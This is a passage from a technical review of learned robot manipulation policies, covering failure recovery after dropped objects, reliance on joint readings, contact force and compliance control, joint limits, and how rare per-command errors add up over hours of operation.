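- Level 2: the object has moved or turned, and the robot needs a different grasp.
- Level 3: the robot must first put the object back into a usable position.
- Level 4: something else is in the way, and the robot must clear it first.

Each policy attempted each scenario ten times, five starting with the gripper open and five with it closed. Each attempt could last up to 26 seconds. The table shows the percentage of attempts that completed the original task, averaged with equal weight across the benchmark's four task groups.

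| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48.4 | 26.4 | 14.2 | 5.1 |
| π0 | 46.8 | 23.9 | 13.6 | 4.3 |
| π0-Fast | 40.0 | 22.9 | 16.0 | 3.9 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 30.4 | 25.6 | 15.3 | 1.3 |
| Wan2-Policy | 17.8 | 16.3 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Cosmos-Predict2-Policy | 15.2 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Under normal conditions OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of attempts. After a failure that required only another try, it succeeded in fewer than half.

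The comparison between policies is less certain. Liu and colleagues retrained all six in one framework, several of them with different base networks from the original releases, so the scores are not those of the published models. Seven of the sixteen detailed scores for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT also match to one decimal place, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

In one recorded failure, the robot does not grasp a black bowl but still moves its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. In another, the robot is told to open the top drawer of a cabinet but makes a placing motion near a plate without having opened anything.

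The recovery scores do not show how common this behavior is, because a policy can go back to the object and still fail. For example, after a juice carton and a moka pot had fallen over, a policy kept reaching for them as if they stood upright. In another scene, a bowl lay too close to a packet of cream cheese, and the policy hit the bowl each time it reached for the cheese.

Such attempts can make matters worse. On the object-handling tasks, average performance fell from 38.3% before the failure to 5.0% after it. In one run, Liu and colleagues saved the simulation's state every 20 steps and restarted the policy from each saved state. The policy could still finish the task from the two states saved before the failure, but from none saved after it.

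In the benchmark, recovery also fell for all policies as the number of actions executed per prediction rose from 4 to 32, or from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds of motion. Less frequent observation is therefore a cause of failed recovery. However, the paper also reports that the predicted chunks were eight actions long, so it is unclear how the robot executed 32.

### What a single image leaves out

A small slip barely changes the camera image. The policies in LIBERO-Recover received images of 224 by 224 pixels. If the scene camera's view is a meter wide, each pixel covers about 4.5 mm, so an object that slides 2 mm between the fingers moves by less than half a pixel. A wrist camera is closer, but the fingers may hide where they touch the object.

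Once the object has fallen, the current image often contains enough information to choose the next action. If a cup is on the table beside an empty gripper, the robot should take the same action whether it has dropped the cup or not yet picked it up. Memory matters when the image is ambiguous. For example, if the object is out of sight, the current frame may not show whether it is in the bin, behind the gripper or on the floor.

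Evidence that memory helps recovery is weak so far. Liu and colleagues gave two policies earlier images from the task, and average recovery rose from 17.8% to 18.9% for GR00T and from 23.0% to 26.8% for OpenVLA-OFT. But these versions had also trained on demonstrations of recovery, according to the paper's appendix. Average recovery was only 1.4 percentage points higher for OpenVLA-OFT, and 2.3 points lower for GR00T, than in versions trained on the same demonstrations without earlier images.

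*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* describes what looked like a lack of longer-term memory in a policy entered in the household robotics challenge. The robot carried a box to the garage and then left without putting it down. The policy succeeded in about 30% of navigation tasks with temporal ensembling, which predicts again at every step, and in all of them when it executed 50 actions at a time without using new observations.

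This seems to contradict the finding that shorter chunks help recovery. Looking more often helps a robot respond to a change, but it also gives a policy without memory more chances to abandon a correct plan. The entrant's comparison changed two things at once, because temporal ensembling also averages the predictions.

### Demonstrations without mistakes

Operators usually record successful runs, and developers often discard failed ones. In such data, the robot almost always moves to the goal after closing its fingers near the object. The policy can learn "move to the goal when the object is in the hand" or "move to the goal when the fingers are closed", and both rules fit the data equally well.

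A few recorded mistakes do little to correct a policy that judges from its fingers alone whether it is holding the object. Suppose 100 demonstrations each contain 40 frames of carrying, and in one of them the operator misses the object and spends 20 extra frames going back for it. The policy is wrong in only those 20 frames, or about 0.5% of the total. Training therefore only weakly discourages the faulty rule, particularly if the fingers are easier to interpret than the image.

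Adding examples of recovery to the training data directly tests this explanation. Four operators recorded 3,184 recoveries for LIBERO-Recover, and Liu and colleagues trained two policies, GR00T and OpenVLA-OFT, on data in which these recoveries made up 40% of the frames. The evaluation used different scenarios from the recordings. The average recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2% for GR00T and from 23.0% to 25.4% for OpenVLA-OFT.

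Policies also make mistakes on the ordinary tasks, where the new skill could have helped, but GR00T's success rate rose only from 86.5% to 87.2% and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 97.1% to 96.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a policy must also recognize a failure as it happens, which is different from acting well when it starts from a failed state. Training covered only about half of the mixture once, so a longer run might have achieved more, but a shortage of recovery examples does not seem to be the whole explanation.

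### Following the gripper instead of the object

Causal confusion occurs when a policy bases its actions on something that merely accompanies the right action in the training data. The rule about closed fingers is an example. Li and colleagues tested it on a real arm that had to pick up a cup and put it in a box. They made the gripper close too early, near the cup but not around it, so the joint readings resembled those of a successful grasp while the cameras showed the cup outside the fingers.

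With its normal inputs, π0 went on to the box with an empty gripper in 46 of 50 trials and went back to the cup in 4. When the researchers replaced the joint readings (proprioception) with zeros, it went on to the box in 17 trials and back to the cup in 33. This experiment measured directly whether the robot carried on, which a recovery score does not. The difference is far too large to be chance, so most of the empty trips depended on the joint readings.

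The 17 remaining trips had another cause, since the policy had no readings to follow. It may have misread the image or continued a familiar sequence. Zeroing the readings also removed the arm's position along with the state of the fingers. Without the position, a policy might return to the cup because it behaves as if the task were just beginning.

A related shortcut is to continue whatever the arm is already doing. The challenge entrant's early policy used the current joint readings to predict actions that extended the existing motion. Its error on held-out recordings was low because recorded motion usually continues, but on the robot it could not start a movement. The entrant's team forced the policy to use the images by hiding the joint readings in 60% of training samples at first and less often later.

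Removing proprioception altogether is a poor remedy. In Li and colleagues' normal trials, it cut π0's success rate from 70% to 40%. On the simulated LIBERO tasks, the rate fell less, from 94.2% to 90.5%. Proprioception also reduces drops when a wrist camera goes black. The finger position could reveal an empty grasp, because fingers that meet nothing usually close further than fingers around a cup. But a policy trained only on successful grasps has no examples of how to respond to that reading.

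ReViP keeps the joint readings and strengthens the visual evidence instead. Once per chunk, a separate vision-language model looks at the scene and the instruction and describes the stage of the task, for example that the robot is not holding the cream cheese. The system converts this description into numbers γ and β, which adjust the policy's internal representation P of the image and instruction:

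adjusted P = P + α × (γ × P + β)

where training sets the strength α. The policy then computes its actions from the adjusted representation and the joint readings. The extra work raised the time per prediction from 45 to 62 ms.

Li and colleagues tested this in simulation by making the robot drop objects. Once the gripper had been closing for a set time, the simulator forced it open, and the policy had 30 to 50 extra steps to pick the object up again. The table gives success rates on the five drop tasks.

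| Dropped object | π0 | π0-Fast | OpenVLA-OFT | ReViP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butter | 24% | 28% | 16% | 46% |
| Cream cheese | 78% | 62% | 42% | 92% |
| Bottle | 26% | 20% | 18% | 66% |
| Carton | 40% | 16% | 12% | 62% |
| Bowl in a cabinet | 20% | 58% | 35% | 46% |

On a real arm, ReViP completed 8 of 10 trials in which the robot dropped a cup and 7 of 10 in which it dropped a toy. The base policy, π0, completed 4 and 3.

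The simulated drop differs from a natural slip because forcing the fingers open also changes the joint readings. A policy that relies on those readings therefore gets a clue that it would not get if a bottle slid out of a closed gripper. π0 recovered from 78% of cheese drops but only 20% of bowl drops, so its tendency to carry on after a drop varies with the object.

### Slip and the sense of touch

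Whether an object slips depends on friction. Two fingers that each press with force N can lift an object of mass m without slipping if

2 × μ × N ≥ m × (g + a)

where μ is the friction coefficient, g is gravity and a is the arm's upward acceleration. For a 0.3 kg bottle with μ = 0.4, each finger must press with 3.7 newtons while the arm is still and with 4.8 newtons while it accelerates upward at 3 m/s². A gripper set to 4 newtons would hold the bottle securely and lose it when the arm speeds up.

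People grip an object slightly harder than they need to keep it from slipping. If it starts to slide, receptors in the skin trigger a reflex that tightens the grip. Zhang and Deng cite experiments in which numbing people's fingertips delayed and weakened this reflex. People then gripped objects too hard or dropped them, even with their hands in full view.

Most robot policies have no touch sensors, and adding one does not guarantee a quick response. Some sensors detect vibration thousands of times a second and can register the start of a slip, but they can't measure steady pressure. Others film a soft pad from the inside and give a detailed picture of the contact, but only 30 to 60 times a second. The policy can also read the sensor too rarely to catch a slip. If it takes a reading every 50 ms and a slip causes a 5 ms vibration, nine out of ten such vibrations fall between two readings.

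Preventing a drop therefore requires a fast loop below the policy, much like the human reflex. OmniTacTune, a system that Zhang and Deng describe, leaves the visual policy unchanged and adds a small network that reads the touch sensor and adjusts the arm's target while a chunk is running. The adjustments are capped at 5% to 15% of the original action. After 40 to 80 minutes of practice on the real robot, success rates on tasks with difficult contact rose from 5–40% to 85–100%. The tasks did not specifically test slipping.

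Noticing an empty gripper is much easier than preventing a drop. After the bottle has fallen, the pressure on the fingers stays at zero, so even a slow sensor would detect the loss at its next reading. A simple program could check the pressure before the arm moves to the bin. A policy that receives the reading itself still needs training data in which the pressure disappears and the right response is to go back.

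### Policies that try again

Some learned policies do return to a lost object. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (Johnson, Alessi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such policy, for a robot that hugs a box with two large inflatable arms and lifts it. The policy learned by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for lifting the box and for staying close to a simple hand-designed grasping motion. It succeeded in 88% of trials on the real robot without further training.

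The hand-designed motion ran the same way whatever happened to the box. The learned policy took a new hold when it needed one and recovered from disturbances. It also sometimes over-corrected aggressively, so a policy that reacts to a lost grip can create a new problem. Unlike most work on VLAs, this study used trial-and-error training, which exposes a policy to its own failed lifts, and a tracker fixed to each box, which measured the position and speed that a camera-based policy has to infer.

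A policy trained by imitation can also retry without anyone having demonstrated it. After training on 22 household tasks, the challenge entrant's policy backed away from objects it had failed to grasp, turned and tried again. The entrant says no demonstration contained this behavior, but doesn't report how often it happened. The policy's final score in the challenge was 1.78%.

A policy can retry a grasp without detecting that the first one failed. An open gripper near an object looks much like the moment before a first grasp, so the usual action leads to another attempt. If the fingers are closed, the situation might resemble carrying the object, and the policy might move on. Broad training data could make retries more likely because it includes approaches from many more positions.

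General-purpose language models that control a robot directly are a stronger counterexample. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, the model from the mirror tests, chose the hand positions and gripper openings for 42 simulated tasks without any robot-specific training. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, compared with 19.3% for the best of the 40 robot policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

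In one test, the researchers shifted every movement by a random distance averaging 10 cm. The model still completed three of eight pickups it could do without the disturbance, and in one recorded run it kept correcting its position until the grasp worked. The set-up encouraged such corrections, because after each movement the model received the distance between the requested and actual hand position and had instructions to check it before assuming the movement had succeeded.

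That feedback alone is not enough. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in only 0.9% of trials with the same instructions and controls. GPT-6 Astra scored only 4.0% on the precision tasks, compared with 16.8% for the best-ranked robot policy. The researchers stopped their trials on real robots after unsafe movements damaged equipment.

In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a record of the whole episode, including earlier images and its own previous answers. The model succeeded in 92.1% of 800 simulated episodes that require memory. In one episode, a cube slid off its target after the robot released it, and the model picked the cube up again. The benchmark still counted the episode as a failure.

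Even with this record, the model stopped too early in 25 of its 63 failures, marking the task complete before the simulator did. Almost all of these failures came from a task in which the robot had to push a cube and finish with an open gripper. The model pushed the cube but kept the gripper closed, in 11 cases still around the stick it had used. These cases fit the definition of false completion, but the model had missed the last step of the task rather than lost an object.

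The counterexamples show that not all learned policies ignore a lost object. Whether a policy continues the grasp depends on the information it receives about the outcome, the failures included in its training and its underlying model. No study has varied these separately, so their relative importance is unknown. The description fits best for VLAs that were trained on successful demonstrations and act on the latest image and joint readings, as many policies now running on robots do.

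A large language model is still too slow to replace them. In the memory tests, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18.3 seconds to choose each movement, while the simulation was paused. A real arm could wait that long before going back for a cube on a table, but not if a bottle were rolling toward the edge.

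## Pushing into obstacles and accelerating into joint limits

Pushing against a shelf and accelerating toward a joint limit look quite different, but both errors begin with a policy commanding a position that the robot cannot reach. This sometimes happens because something solid is in the way, or because a joint would have to turn past the end of its travel. The servo still drives the arm toward that position.

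### How an unreachable target becomes force

For a target that stands still, the servo law given earlier reduces to

torque = Kp × (target − actual) − Kd × velocity

Once the arm has stopped against an obstacle, its velocity is zero and only the first term remains, so the torque depends on the gap and the stiffness alone.

The formula doesn't include the reason for the gap, so the servo produces the same torque whether the arm is pressing a sponge onto a plate, as intended, or has run into a cupboard. According to Zhang and Deng, the servo keeps pushing until something gives way or a limit trips.

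The same relation holds at the hand, where engineers give the stiffness in newtons per meter. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a target 5 cm inside a wall produces

1,000 N/m × 0.05 m = 50 N

which is about the weight of 5 kg. The arm keeps up this push for as long as the target stays there.

If the policy keeps commanding forward movement, the force depends on the position from which each step is measured. Suppose the hand is touching the wall and the policy commands another 1 cm forward, 20 times a second. The table applies when neither the wall nor the arm gives way and the motors can deliver the force.

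| Starting point of each step | After 0.25 s | After 0.5 s | After 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last commanded position | 50 N | 100 N | 200 N |
| Measured position at the start of a ten-action chunk | 50 N | 100 N | 100 N |
| Current measured position | 10 N | 10 N | 10 N |

In the middle row, the force climbs to 100 N during each chunk and drops back to 10 N when the next one begins. Measuring every step from the current position keeps the force small, but an arm that holds a weight can slowly sink, because each command to stay put sets the arm's sagged position as the new target.

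These figures describe steady pushing. The force of the initial impact depends on the arm's momentum and how quickly it stops. If 4 kg of arm moving at 0.5 m/s stops in 5 ms, the average force is 400 N, almost regardless of the servo's stiffness. A softer servo mainly reduces the push that follows.

### Why policies command positions inside obstacles

A camera can show that a hand is touching a table, but it shows little about how hard the hand is pressing, because a rigid table bends by far less than a pixel. *Force2Act* (Murugan, Zhao and Duan, 2026) points out that two interactions can look alike but involve different loads. Joint position readings alone do not reveal the force either, because the force depends on the gap between the measured positions and the target positions.

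Larger data sets have not supplied the missing force data. Xie and Correll (2025), in *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models*, found that large general-purpose robot models learn from images, language and the positions of the joints or hand. Google's Gemini Robotics, for instance, used 2,000 to 5,000 recordings for each of six tasks, collected over 12 months, and none of the recordings included force data.

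Operators also avoid bumping into things, so the demonstrations contain few examples of an arm hitting an unexpected obstacle and backing off. However, they contain many examples of deliberate pushing, such as closing a drawer. A policy may therefore learn that pushing against something solid usually leads to progress.

Another cause is the way operators record demonstrations. Typically, the operator moves a leader arm and the robot, called the follower, tracks it. *LocoPilot* (2026) describes such a system, in which the follower uses a servo law like the one above. To press on a table with 10 N at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the operator moves the leader 1 cm below the height of the tabletop, while the follower stops at the surface. If the log stores the leader's position as the action, the 1 cm offset is the only record of the intended force.

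*PAPRLE (Plug-And-Play Robotic Limb Environment)* (2025) uses this gap to let the operator feel the grip. Its leader device converts the difference between the two grippers' positions into force, which rises when the robot's gripper has closed on an object and the operator keeps squeezing. But a gap also opens when the operator moves faster than the follower's speed limit allows, so a logged gap can come from either pressure or delay.

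A policy trained on such data has to command positions inside solid objects to do its job. The force is right only if the surface is where it was in training. If the table in the example is 2 cm higher, the same target produces 30 N, and if it is 2 cm lower, the hand does not touch it.

Murugan and colleagues saw this on a real arm that had to press on a box from above and push it along. The demonstrations used a flat table. On a 10-degree incline, one position-based policy, ManiFlow, kept its target below the raised top of the box, and the arm pressed far harder than the operators had. The policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on the incline and only 10 of 20 on the flat table, so the excess force can't be detected from success counts alone.

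Reinforcement learning can also teach a policy to aim through obstacles. *Learning Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Skills via Privileged Action* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes making a hard grasping task easier by letting the simulated arm pass through the table at first. A virtual floor started 30 cm below the tabletop and moved up 10 cm whenever the success rate passed 70%. When the real tabletop became solid again, the policy often kept trying to push through it. Earlier projects that relaxed collisions had added a reward penalty for this. Mao and colleagues did not, and relied on further training stages to replace the habit.

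### Why joints run into their limits

Like contact force, joint limits are absent from the training objective unless a designer adds them. *VRA* (2026) describes a four-legged robot whose learned controller is "entirely unaware" of limits on joint position and speed, which a separate layer underneath enforces. Recording equipment can also reduce what a policy learns about the limits. In *FACTR* (2025), the leader arm pushes back before the operator can move it beyond the follower's joint range. This protects the robot during recording, but the data may then contain few examples of steering away from a limit.

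Relative commands can accumulate at a joint limit as they do at a wall. Suppose a joint has reached its mechanical stop and the policy keeps adding 0.02 radian to the last target, 20 times a second. After one second, the target is 0.4 radian (about 23 degrees) beyond the stop. If the policy then reverses at the same rate, the target takes another second to return to range. The joint presses against its stop during that second, so the robot would seem not to respond to the correction.

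Commands for the hand cause a different problem, because software has to convert them into joint angles. Near certain arm positions, called singularities, a small hand movement requires a very large joint movement. A straight elbow is the simplest case. Take an arm with two 40 cm links that reaches straight out from the shoulder:

reach = 0.8 m × cos(elbow bend / 2)

The arm has to straighten its elbow by about 2 degrees to extend its reach from 60 to 61 cm, but by 18 degrees to extend it from 79 to 80 cm. If the policy commands that last centimeter within 50 ms, the elbow must average 6.3 rad/s, more than twice the speed that the Franka Research 3 allows for its first joint. No joint angles can reach a target at 81 cm, so the arm's response depends on how the conversion software handles the failure.

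Xie and Correll note that policies trained on joint angles are less prone to these problems because they need no such conversion. However, joint angles depend on the robot's build, so a policy trained on them does not transfer easily to an arm with different proportions.

An arm with seven joints can often reach the same hand position with its elbow in several places, so a controller can choose an elbow position that keeps the joints away from their limits. In *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022), some commanded hand positions still brought a joint to its limit. The software then discarded the new command and resent the previous target. This protects the joint, but the arm may stall if the policy keeps repeating the same command.

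A limit check can also come too late. Software that rejects only targets beyond the limit will accept one just inside it, however fast the joint is moving. To stop in time, a joint has to satisfy

speed ≤ √(2 × maximum deceleration × remaining distance)

A joint that is 0.05 radian from its limit and can decelerate at no more than 10 rad/s² can stop in time only if it is moving at 1 rad/s or slower. At 2 rad/s, it would need 0.2 radian to stop, so even under full braking it would hit the limit at about 1.7 rad/s.

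*Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) uses a version of this formula that also accounts for movement during the next control step. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020) limits the policy to accelerations that leave enough distance to brake. Two trained networks each produced 1,000 trajectories without exceeding a position or speed limit, although their task rewarded moving as fast as possible. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (2021) extends the idea to obstacles by simulating each action together with the braking that would follow it.

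*TrueÆdapt* (2020) warns that ignoring joint limits can permanently damage a joint, but few studies have counted how often learned policies reach those limits in normal use. The clearest figures come from the frozen-camera tests described earlier. We therefore have better evidence for the mechanisms above than for how often they occur.

### How often robots push too hard

There is better evidence for collisions. In *ProgVLA*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a small VLA on a real six-joint arm, running each of ten tasks ten times in a toy kitchen and on a white table. The robot failed 32 times. The most common cause, with 10 cases, was obstruction by other objects, such as a green cup or a pot between the arm and the red cup it had to move. Collisions with the table edge were among the rarer causes.

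Kim and colleagues recorded the training data in the same two places and drew the starting positions from the same range, so these obstacles were not new to the policy. The robot did not measure force, so the count does not show whether the arm pushed hard against the pot or merely got stuck.

Simulation can record the forces. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) rescored ordinary benchmark runs without changing the tasks. They tested 18 policies on LIBERO's tabletop tasks and nine on RoboCasa-365, a set of kitchen tasks. Up to eight rules applied to each task, and a run that broke any of them counted as unsafe. One rule limits contact force to 200 N, a threshold adapted from a technical specification for robots that work beside people. Others forbid moving a bystander object more than 5 mm or tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees.

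Fifteen of the LIBERO policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one rule, depending on the policy. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark with its own 66 scenarios, also found that policies still often complete tasks unsafely. In its tests, changes to the scene or the camera image reduced safety far more than ordinary changes in wording did.

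The overall figures mix hard contact with milder events, such as a nudged bowl. Fan and colleagues also counted violations of each rule separately, including those in failed runs. Contact force exceeded 200 N at some point in 12.2% of LIBERO runs and 40.3% of RoboCasa-365 runs. The arm or gripper pressed on furniture with more than 200 N in 35.6% of the kitchen runs where the rule against this applied.

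In a typical run that broke the force limit, the longest stretch above 200 N lasted one control step (50 ms) on LIBERO and four steps (200 ms) on RoboCasa-365. These contacts look more like knocks and short shoves than an arm pressing against a wall for seconds. When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that lasted at least two steps, the number of force violations fell by 64% on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365.

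The size of the brief force peaks is uncertain because the simulator computes contact only once per step and partly smooths them out. The results also depend on the force limit. With a limit of 500 N and the other rules unchanged, the average share of RoboCasa-365 successes that counted as unsafe fell from 45.9% to 25.5%. On one task, taking an object out of a drawer, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, so the task or the rule may be flawed. Despite these caveats, hard contact during successful runs is too common in these simulated kitchens to count as a long-tail error. The rare error would be contact hard enough to break something, which the benchmark does not measure.

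Among five policies tested from the same starting positions on RoboCasa-365, the success rate ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%, so the more capable policies were not gentler. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the training objective does not account for contact force.

They also tried to train π0.5 to act more safely. They collected 1,600 runs on one group of LIBERO tasks and built 607 pairs of successful runs that began identically, one safe and one unsafe. They then trained the policy to prefer the safe run in each pair. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Almost all the unsafe runs in the training data had displaced an object, so the experiment does not show that the same method would reduce force.

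### Making the arm give way

Compliance, the inverse of stiffness, is how far an arm gives way per newton of force applied to it. Zhang and Deng describe three ways to add it underneath a policy that still outputs positions.

Passive compliance puts physical springs into the hardware, for example in the wrist or between a motor and its joint. The springs react without sensing or computation, so they can also soften the initial impact. Their stiffness is fixed when the engineer designs the arm.

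Impedance control imitates a spring in software. Xie and Correll give the relation as

force = M × acceleration + D × velocity + K × (position − target)

where the force is the one at the hand, and M, D and K are the mass, damping and stiffness that the engineer wants the hand to have. The controller measures how far the hand is from its target and commands the motor torques that such a spring and damper would produce. The engineer can change K between tasks or even during a movement. But the motors must deliver torque accurately, as those of the Franka and KUKA iiwa arms do. Conventional industrial arms do not, because friction in their high-ratio gearboxes hides the outside force.

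Admittance control works on those stiff arms. A sensor at the wrist measures the force, and the controller shifts the position target by the distance a spring of a chosen stiffness would compress under that force. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a force of 20 N moves the target back 2 cm.

A wrist sensor registers only contact beyond the wrist, such as a held box touching a shelf, so it misses an elbow leaning on a cupboard. According to Fan and colleagues, detecting the elbow's contact requires either an estimate from joint torque or current, or touch sensors on the arm or the furniture. *LocoPilot* makes such an estimate from motor current without a force sensor, though it aims only to give the operator a useful cue.

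Zhang, Larby and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual model control for compliant reaching under uncertainties*, measured how much compliance reduces the force a robot exerts when blocked. As a low-cost humanoid robot reached toward a target, a person stopped its hand halfway and held it. A conventional controller that tracked joint positions pushed with up to 35.77 N, while a controller that pulled the hand toward the target with a soft virtual spring reached only 4.53 N. When the person let go, the robot with the spring controller continued to where it would have gone without the interruption. Both controllers were designed by hand, so the experiment shows how the controller beneath a policy can limit force, but not how a learned policy would behave.

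The soft arm was less accurate, however. With a virtual stiffness of 45 N/m, it stopped about 5 cm short of its target even in free space, because at that stiffness a 5 cm error produces only 2.25 N of force, which was not enough to overcome friction. The table shows the trade-off for three stiffness values. The last column gives how far the arm sags under a half-kilogram object whose weight the controller does not compensate for.

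| Stiffness | Push with a target 5 cm inside a wall | Error from 2.25 N of friction | Sag under 0.5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 N/m | 2.25 N | 50 mm | 109 mm |
| 300 N/m | 15 N | 7.5 mm | 16 mm |
| 1,000 N/m | 50 N | 2.3 mm | 4.9 mm |

No single stiffness setting suits both pushing past a curtain and plugging in a cable. Teleoperation has the same conflict, because a stiff follower robot copies the operator accurately but hits unexpected obstacles hard. *Intention assimilation control for accurate tracking with variable impedance in teleoperation* (2026) proposes estimating where the operator intends to go, so that a soft follower can keep up.

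The virtual-spring work also includes a design that keeps the target from getting too far ahead of the hand. A constant force pulls a virtual cart toward the goal, and a spring connects the cart to the robot's hand. If an obstacle stops the hand, the cart soon stops too, and the push settles at the constant force the engineer chose. The movement resumes when the obstacle is gone. A similar design for a learned policy would need a controller that holds back the policy's targets while the arm is blocked.

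### Policies that measure or command force

Another approach is to give the policy force readings, but this has limited benefit if the policy still outputs only positions. In simulated tests by Murugan and colleagues, ForceVLA, a VLA that receives force measurements, never tipped a block upright against a wall in 150 trials and wiped a bottle clean in only 2 of 50. Both tasks need steady pressure, which a position target produces only through its tracking error. On a real arm, ForceVLA succeeded in 13 of 20 plug insertions, but in most of these the plug stopped short of the demonstrated depth while the arm pushed hard against the socket.

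*Force2Act* therefore outputs a force along with each position. A planning network predicts both for the next eight steps, or about half a second. Between plans, a faster component uses simple laws of friction to set the pressing force at every step. For example, when the hand presses on an object to drag it, the pressing force has to grow with the sideways load, or the hand slips. The controller then regulates force in the pressing direction and position in the other directions.

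Across 305 simulated trials of five tasks, Force2Act succeeded in 93.8%, compared with 77.0% for the best alternative. On the block task, its faster part cut failures from 30 to 10 in 150 trials. In 120 trials on a real arm, Force2Act succeeded in 94.2%, while no alternative succeeded in more than 27.5%.

The method needs a force sensor at the wrist and controls force in only one direction. It was weaker at inserting a USB plug in simulation, where sideways alignment within 1 mm matters more than pressure. It succeeded in 76% of trials, the same as a policy without force input, while two other force-aware methods reached 96%. The planned force grows with the measured load, so it could also rise when the arm pushes against a stuck object, which makes the controller's cap on pressing force important. None of the tasks tested how the arm reacts to an obstacle it was not supposed to touch.

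A policy can instead command stiffness, so that the arm is firm while it positions a part and soft when contact is likely. Zhang and Deng note that only a few policies do this. ACP, one of the methods compared with Force2Act, predicts stiffness from force readings. It wiped the simulated bottle clean in every trial. On the real arm, it tipped the block used in the demonstrations in 18 of 20 trials but a heavier one in only 3, which suggests that it had learned the stiffness that suited the original block.

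*Impedance Cloning* (2026) uses demonstrations to learn where the operator was trying to go, and from that infers the torque the operator would apply. While the robot works on its own, this torque drives the leader arm, and the reaction force from the follower corrects the leader's motion. The drawback is that a second arm has to keep running after the demonstrations are over.

Other systems leave the policy unchanged and use a vision-language model to choose the stiffness. *OmniVIC* (2025) varies it between 300 and 1,000 and lowers it during contact. If these values are in newtons per meter, an arm with a target 5 cm inside a wall would press on the wall with 15 to 50 N. The vision-language model processes camera images only about once a second, so it can prepare the arm for contacts it predicts but cannot react to sudden ones. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) adds fast force feedback to handle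 sudden contacts, and reports higher success and fewer force violations than VLAs that output only positions.

Xie and Correll doubt that most current policies need explicit force control. They reviewed 25 projects with 64 experiments and concluded that, apart from a few tasks such as pouring, inserting pegs and handling delicate objects, imitation-learned robots do not yet move in ways where force matters. They also say that a compliant controller or a well-designed mechanism can often provide the same benefits. Their conclusion is about task performance, but when an arm runs into a shelf, force matters however simple the task is. A compliant controller is the cheaper remedy if the motors can already deliver accurate torque and the task tolerates an error of a few millimeters.

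## How failures at low rates add up to damaged hardware

Even if only one command in a million causes a violent jump or a hard push, a robot that receives 50 commands a second will make such an error about every 5.6 hours of motion on average, or more than once per eight-hour shift.

### Failures per command, per task and per hour

Researchers usually count failures per task, while a factory manager also needs to know how often the robot fails per hour. Suppose each command is harmful with probability p and a task takes n commands. Then

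chance of at least one harmful command per task = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to n × p as long as that product is small. A one-minute task at 50 commands a second takes 3,000 commands.

| Harmful commands | One-minute tasks affected | Average time between harmful commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 3.3 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.3% | 5.6 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.003% | 556 hours |

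The policy in the middle row would issue no harmful commands in 99.7% of its tasks, so a test of a few hundred runs could easily miss the problem.

A robot can also fail more often per hour without becoming less reliable per task. *Habilis-β* (2026), from the company Tommoro Robotics, describes a VLA that repeated each of three simulated tasks for an hour. If the robot ran out of time on a task, the simulator reset it, which counted as an intervention. Training the policy on sped-up demonstrations barely changed its success rate (76.8% before, 78.5% after). It completed 573 tasks an hour instead of 251, but the average time between interventions fell from 72 to 39 seconds.

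### Clustered and harmless errors

The table assumes that each command fails independently, but a learned policy's errors are linked because all the actions in a chunk come from the same observation. Suppose the robot executes 25 actions per chunk, and a bad prediction spoils all 25. If one command in a million is still harmful, the harmful commands now come in half-second bursts about 139 hours apart. These bursts are rarer than single bad commands would be, but more dangerous, because half a second gives the arm time to reach a bad target, whereas the servo may smooth over one that lasts 20 ms.

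Failures can also cluster over minutes, because the situation that caused one failure is often still there at the next attempt. In the real-robot trials of *Habilis-β*, a humanoid picked items from two bins. After five interventions in a row, the researchers shuffled the items by hand in case the pile was unusually difficult. The best policy failed 17.3% of its attempts. If its failures had been independent, the chance of any given five attempts all failing would have been about 1 in 6,500, so a run of five would have suggested a difficult pile rather than bad luck. In a factory, there may be nobody to shuffle the items, and a robot that hits the same edge at every attempt repeatedly loads the same joint.

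Many errors do no damage. Suh and colleagues froze π0.5's wrist camera after the gripper had closed, and the policy still finished the task in 69.3% of episodes. Sustained high force occurred in 2.0% of episodes, compared with 36.0% when the camera was frozen from the start, partly because a later fault leaves less time for something to go wrong. The same fault can be harmless or dangerous depending on when it happens. The rate of damage is the rate of errors multiplied by the chance that an error does harm.

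Success rates don't measure the chance of hardware damage. A robot can knock hard against a cupboard and still put the cup away, as happened in many of the simulated kitchen runs described earlier. If the knock cracked a gear tooth, the failure would only show up weeks later.

### How many clean trials a low rate requires

If a policy fails with probability p per trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the clean trials leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

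(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

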